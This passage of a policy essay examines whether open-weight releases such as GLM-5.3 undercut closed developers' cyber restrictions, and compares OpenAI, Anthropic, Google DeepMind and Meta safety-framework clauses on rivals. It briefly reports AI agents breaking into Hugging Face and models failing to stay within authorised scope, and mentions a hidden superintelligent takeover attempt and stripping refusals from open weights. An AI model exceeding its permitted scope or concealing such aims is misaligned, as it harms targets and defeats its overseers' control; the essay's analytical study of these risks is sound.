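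This is fairly good evidence that AI is changing hacking, but much weaker evidence about open weights. As far as investigators could tell, none of the campaigns above ran on GLM-5.3. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a higher number of disclosed flaws doesn't mean successful attacks have risen at the same rate. Some of the increase came from defenders using restricted models. Microsoft's largest-ever update, in October, addressed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help. Programmes like Glasswing were partly meant to achieve this, but on a graph of disclosures it would look as if security were getting worse.

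Lambert's argument is also weak because he used a release in August to judge a hypothetical one in April, and Glasswing's partners had 20 weeks in between to repair software. If they used the time well, they were partly responsible for the calm September, and an open-weight Mythos in April would have done more damage than GLM-5.3 did. If the repairs reached few users, as the low patch counts suggest, the staged rollout achieved less, the two releases are more comparable, and Lambert's claim is more plausible.

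His first verdict was also early. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies began on 25 September, a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the attacks became public in mid-October. A compromise of a backup program's update servers, also being discussed that month, had run from April to July. Intruders who want to stay hidden can do so for months, so a first month without reported attacks is weak evidence in any direction.

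Part of the disagreement is about how much harm is tolerable. Lambert argues that a working exploit is only one step, since a criminal with a Firefox exploit still has to build a website and get victims to visit it. He expects people to muddle through. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open models and that the damage may run to billions of dollars. But it argues that society can wait to see how bad criminal hacking gets and then respond, whereas a superintelligent AI attempting a takeover would try to avoid alerting anyone until it was too late.

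That argument assumes people can see how bad the harm gets and what is causing it. If investigators can't tell an attack made with an open model run privately from one made with a closed model or with none, a government may restrict the wrong thing or do nothing. No one in the debate said beforehand how many breaches or how much lost money would count as a disaster, so both sides could claim that the October incidents supported them.

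### What would measure substitution

Providers and security companies already hold most of the data needed for a better estimate, but in separate places.

One way to follow a group after a ban is through the traces it leaves on its victims. The phishing operators whom OpenAI banned in 2025 were developing malicious software that overlapped with programs two security companies already tracked. Those companies can keep watching for it whatever model its makers use. If the group's attacks stopped for six months after the ban, the ban had some effect. If they continued at the same rate, the group had found a substitute, which could be another model or its old methods. OpenAI says the people it catches mostly use AI to speed up work they already knew how to do, so old methods may often be enough.

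Another method compares requests before and after a rival's release, as OpenAI could have done with DALL·E 2's refusals. For the month before and the month after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, a developer would count requests from accounts it had already refused for cyber misuse. It would compare them with requests from accounts it had refused for ordinary fraud, which GLM-5.3 did little to change. The June release of GLM-5.2 would give a less clear result, because it came four days after the American government had shut down Anthropic's newest models.

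Even a clean result would show only who left, and the substitution share also depends on who then succeeded. To learn that, researchers need to find the same people again. They could do so through servers that attackers have left exposed, which researchers can find without any provider's help. Suppose they found 50 attackers this way, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised 20 as people they had banned. The providers would then have banned 40% of the attackers found this way, and the files on the servers would show what the banned ones had used next. Unit 42's case was one such match, since OpenAI had flagged an account before Unit 42 contacted the company. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious copies of Cairn, enough for a small first attempt.

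The estimate would need to separate kinds of misuser, as the formula showed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Zhang designed the scheme for tests before a release, but a developer could apply it to the accounts it bans. The developer might then learn, for example, that most skilled groups carried on after a ban while most casual offenders gave up. That would be a reason to keep restrictions even if they looked useless against the skilled groups.

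Companies that host open models for paying customers could fill another gap by publishing how many accounts they close for cyber misuse, and for which models. Many people who switch will rent the model from these companies, so the attackers who remained unseen would mostly be those who can afford their own machines or who use models small enough to run at home.

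## How developers' rules and release decisions respond to rivals

Misuse records can't yet show how many refused users succeed elsewhere, so developers have had to make decisions without knowing this. Several have published rules for when a rival releases a dangerous capability first. These rules show what each company thought such a release would change, or at least what it wanted to be free to argue.

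### OpenAI's clause on other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI rates a model's capability as High or Critical in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The company promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

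The April 2025 version has a section on marginal risk. OpenAI reasoned that another developer might produce a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk everyone faces and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
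- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be misusers, restriction still stopped 196 people at a substitution share of 80%. If the harm were a biological attack, giving access to another 196 people would meaningfully increase the risk by almost any standard. OpenAI could honestly meet the condition only if nearly everyone it refused already had an adequate substitute, or if the safeguard it dropped had little effect.

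OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. When the rival is a hosted model, the condition limits OpenAI because its safeguards would have to be more protective than the rival's. It limits OpenAI much less when the rival is an open-weight model whose refusals people can remove, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. A single working filter on OpenAI's servers would then be more protective than the rival.

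A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without this clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. That comparison doesn't have to meet the three conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might find the comparison there.

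Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when the framework came out. A company that makes its safeguards depend on its rivals' gives everyone a reason to expect less of it. The defence is that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company would break it under pressure, and that a stated condition at least obliges OpenAI to announce any change to its safeguards.

The clause covers only protection. It does not cover how a rival's release affects the evidence OpenAI gathers from its own users, and gathering that evidence is the other reason for a staged rollout.

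### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic rewrote its equivalent rules in February 2026 as version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. However, a footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

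Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic changed its rules in anticipation of this situation, which it wrote had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

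*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Strict rules can therefore make the evidence they depend on less reliable.

Three commitments in Version 3 depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

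- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it does.
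- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation a strong open-weight release creates. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It added a point to this effect in version 3.1, in April 2026. Its changelog through version 3.4, effective 8 July, lists no other change to the commitments about competitors.

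Anthropic also set rules for arguing from marginal risk. If it judges the risk from the whole industry's systems to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. These rules mostly determine who must approve and what the public must be told, while OpenAI's conditions restrict what it may do to its safeguards.

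Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best-known recent response to the prospect of rival releases, but the company's policy doesn't seem to have required it. The policy has four capability thresholds, and none is specifically about hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their users, and one concerns automated research.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the use of the clauses

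Google DeepMind made a broader reservation, without listing conditions like OpenAI's, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers apply them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, makes the comparison part of its risk ratings. Meta reserved its most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and its next rating for one that gives significant help towards it. On a literal reading, a rival's release could lower a Meta model's rating even if the model itself had not changed, because its help would no longer be unique.

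| Developer | What a rival's release can change | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires for High and Critical models | Three conditions, including public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic | Whether it must delay a model that could automate AI research | Disclosure, plus approval by two bodies if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Whether it adopts its own recommended protections | No specific conditions |
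| Meta | How dangerous it considers its own model | The wording of the definitions |

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked its clause, since the second condition would have required a public announcement. By late August 2026 it had a plausible case for invoking it. GLM-5.3 may well have met OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity, which includes automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, and anyone could run the model without safeguards.

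OpenAI instead became stricter. On 18 August, four days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security for its research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. A week after GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity, which brought stronger safeguards.

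This is weak evidence about how OpenAI weighs competition. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it had a strong reason to tighten its rules whatever Z.ai did. The clause also probably did not apply to Astra. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in only about one attempt in eight. As with the end of the DALL·E 2 waitlist, outsiders can't separate the effect of competition from that of other events that month.

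OpenAI may revise or drop the clause. The Free Press Journal reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told Axios that the company also felt an urgent need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. A new version could therefore strengthen or weaken the link between OpenAI's safeguards and its rivals' releases.

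### Marginal risk as a release standard

The clauses from OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the idea that a release matters only for the risk it adds. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for judging misuse studies by whether they assess this added risk. They did not say how much added risk would be acceptable, so a developer that uses the method to decide on a release has to set its own limit.

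A marginal risk estimate also depends on what the model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues compared a world with open models to one without any, where people would still have search engines and closed models. Developers who estimate marginal risk for a release usually consider only how much risk their model adds beyond the open models people can already download, and they nearly always get a smaller estimate.

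OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, show how the narrower comparison works. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that weights can't be taken back once they are released. Its researchers then trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, the way they feared an attacker would, to be as good as possible at hacking competitions and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to biological threats. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

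OpenAI asked whether the altered gpt-oss-120b reached High capability and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The altered model did not reach High, and it performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below High. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba came close to the altered model without any such training. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier.

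The second comparison was demanding because OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of its model that it had trained with rivals' models as released. Training the rivals the same way would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss-120b's contribution look even smaller. However, the decision depended mostly on the first test. If gpt-oss-120b had reached High, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that still worked after publication, or a case under the marginal-risk clause. The gpt-oss decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would publish a dangerous model because a rival had already done so.

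### Small additions and a fixed baseline

The main objection to marginal risk as a standard, made in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that small additions can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers may release any open model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the best existing one. Ten releases in a row that each raise it by 8% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by 116% (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16).

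This depends on each model being somewhat better than the last. Ten equally capable models would add little after the first, because most people who wanted the capability would already have it. The objection is therefore strongest in fields such as cybersecurity, where open models have improved every few months.

A developer can answer the objection by keeping the starting point fixed. If the same 10% limit applied to the total increase since the first comparison, the second release would fail, with a total of about 17%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written fixed baselines into their rules. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace a specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, where "otherwise" could mean, for example,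 a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore can't make either company's model count as less capable.

But OpenAI then uses a moving baseline to decide what safeguards such a model needs. Its marginal-risk clause compares its safeguards with those on rivals' current systems, so the requirements can change as those systems do, even though a fixed baseline determines when the rules apply.

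A fixed baseline measures how much exposure has grown, but it isn't enough to decide whether the tenth developer should release its model. If nine others have already published, the tenth can prevent only its own 8% increase by holding back. It would be refusing a release because of risks that other companies created. An old baseline also becomes less informative over time, because once several free models exceed the tools of 2021, exceeding them no longer distinguishes a new model.

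Both figures are needed because the total since the fixed date shows governments and defenders how much they have to prepare for, while the marginal figure shows what one company's restraint would achieve. Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring both, since the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small.

### GPT-6 Cyber

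On 5 November 2026, ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI announced a model trained specifically for security work. The model can find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that misuse could make cyberattacks much more powerful.

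These customers belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) described Daybreak's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, and Daybreak Red offered a specialised model for confirming exploits and more advanced research. OpenAI kept both tiers for GPT-6 Cyber and gave the model to Red customers first.

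OpenAI said it expanded Daybreak because defenders had a narrowing window to prepare, and it wanted trusted defenders to have such models before attackers used offensive AI at scale. It did not claim that vetting would keep the capability scarce. Glasswing was based on the same reasoning, and a rival's open-weight release weakens that reasoning only to the extent that the rival's model can do the same work.

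GLM-5.3 probably couldn't match GPT-6 Cyber at hacking. OpenAI raised its cyber rating from High to Critical for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model completed 95% of the tasks in a test of attacks on business software, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and helped researchers build working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that the restriction still kept some capability from attackers who were refused access and turned to GLM-5.3, at least those who needed the additional skill.

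A criminal who wants to break into a small, badly defended company can probably manage with an open-weight model, and may be better off than the company's own security staff. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They want wider access for defenders, which OpenAI could grant without opening the model to everyone. OpenAI took a step in that direction in August when it began supplying its cyber models through security companies, as its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains.

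Limiting access to vetted users can also teach OpenAI whether the model itself misbehaves, and a rival's release does not reduce what OpenAI can learn about this. Vetted users reveal little about misuse, but an agent working for an honest person may still attack the wrong target. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident. In a test that tempts a model to exceed its permitted scope, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

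If that rate held in real use, OpenAI should expect seven breaches of scope in 10,000 jobs. The chance of having seen none would be about even after 1,000 jobs and about one in 1,100 after 10,000. The Vanguard USA reports that thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, so a programme of that size could produce enough jobs within weeks. The customers would stay even if attackers switched to GLM-5.3, and OpenAI could not learn how its own model behaves by studying GLM-5.3. Rival releases therefore do not reduce this kind of learning, which becomes more important as models act for longer without supervision.

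OpenAI may also be protecting its reputation, as with Voice Engine. After the summer's break-ins, it would have had difficulty defending a decision to release a stronger hacking model to the public.

### Sharing incidents and testing together

Pooling misuse reports would do the most to restore the evidence that the first developer's logs lose when a rival releases a model. In the Poisson example, a rival that caught half the cases on its own service and reported the result brought the evidence from 2.5 to 1 back up to about 140 to 1. Sharing reports could also reduce exposure. Suppose that, of the 784 people who switched to a rival in the first example, 500 went to hosted services and 284 to open weights. If the hosted services recognised and refused all 500, restriction would stop 696 people instead of 196.

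In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a limited agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how much its members share. The Zhuhai attacker whom OpenAI refused went on to use DeepSeek, which is not a member, so even complete sharing within the Forum would not have covered that case. Sharing the identities of banned users also raises privacy problems, and one company's mistake could shut an honest researcher out of the other companies' services too.

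Government institutes provide another kind of evidence when they test models jointly. The British and American institutes tested versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 together before their release in late 2024, and in 2026 they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Such tests show what a rival's model can do and how easily people can defeat its safeguards, which OpenAI would need to "rigorously confirm" before using its clause. A public institute would also be a more credible judge than a competitor, so Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview would have carried more weight if it had come from CAISI.

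The tests don't show who misuses a model or how often, so they can't replace logs. They limit exposure only if they happen before release and somebody acts on the results. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, after people had been downloading it for at least a week.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If rivals admitted the same assessors, the assessors could compare safeguards that companies won't show each other. Anthropic's second and third commitments depend on such evidence about its competitors.

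### Agreeing on a pace

Slower releases across the industry would lengthen every developer's rollout stages. On 30 November OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not lose business to careless ones. They would first have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

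The proposal addresses the problem in the earlier race example, where the prospect of losing 7% of the market was enough to make a company skip a useful stage. If the rival must stop at the same threshold, the company loses no market share by waiting. An agreement could therefore limit exposure and let the company learn from its staged rollout again, because the stages would have time to finish and their findings could still change a decision.

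Coordination among developers is the hardest remedy to put into practice. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of them can show strong safety measures. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 33%. If every company promised to be careful only when the others were, they could remain all careful or all careless, so some company would have to be careful first or verify that the others were.

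So far individual companies have paused alone. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models in September, despite the harm to its competitive position. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a competitive loss, but both followed problems with OpenAI's own models, so they are weak evidence of whether it would wait because a rival had agreed to. An agreement also couldn't recall weights that people already have, so it could limit only future capabilities.

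### Staging weights and using the delay

A developer of open-weight models can host a model before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did for 11 days with GLM-5.3. A longer hosted stage would inform the decision to publish only if the developer said in advance what result would stop or delay the release. OpenAI's framework contains part of such a rule, since publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if the model is already available through OpenAI's servers.

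Hosting a model before releasing its weights limits exposure only until the weights come out. If a comparable open-weight model is already available, the delay protects almost nobody, although the developer can still use what it learns while hosting to improve the version it publishes.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, assumes in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that capabilities will spread. She argues that preventing a capability from spreading becomes harder as the cost of reproducing it falls. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and she wants governments and companies to use it to strengthen defences.

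Glasswing and Daybreak are attempts to do this for software. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI is using a significant amount of its computing power to find and fix flaws in open-source code for free, and has announced a $1 billion initiative to support people defending infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 issues. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI prepared patches as well as reports, which matters because many of Glasswing's volunteer maintainers could not keep up with reports alone.

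The deadline is still close. If an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Cyber four months after its announcement, it will do so in early March 2027. Landolt and colleagues allow nine weeks for users to install a patch, so maintainers would have to publish theirs by about 1 January. If the open-weight model took seven months instead, they would have until early April.

The time before a capability becomes widely available protects people only if somebody starts using it to prepare at the beginning. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. The advice was sound but late, because ElevenLabs' customers could already clone voices.
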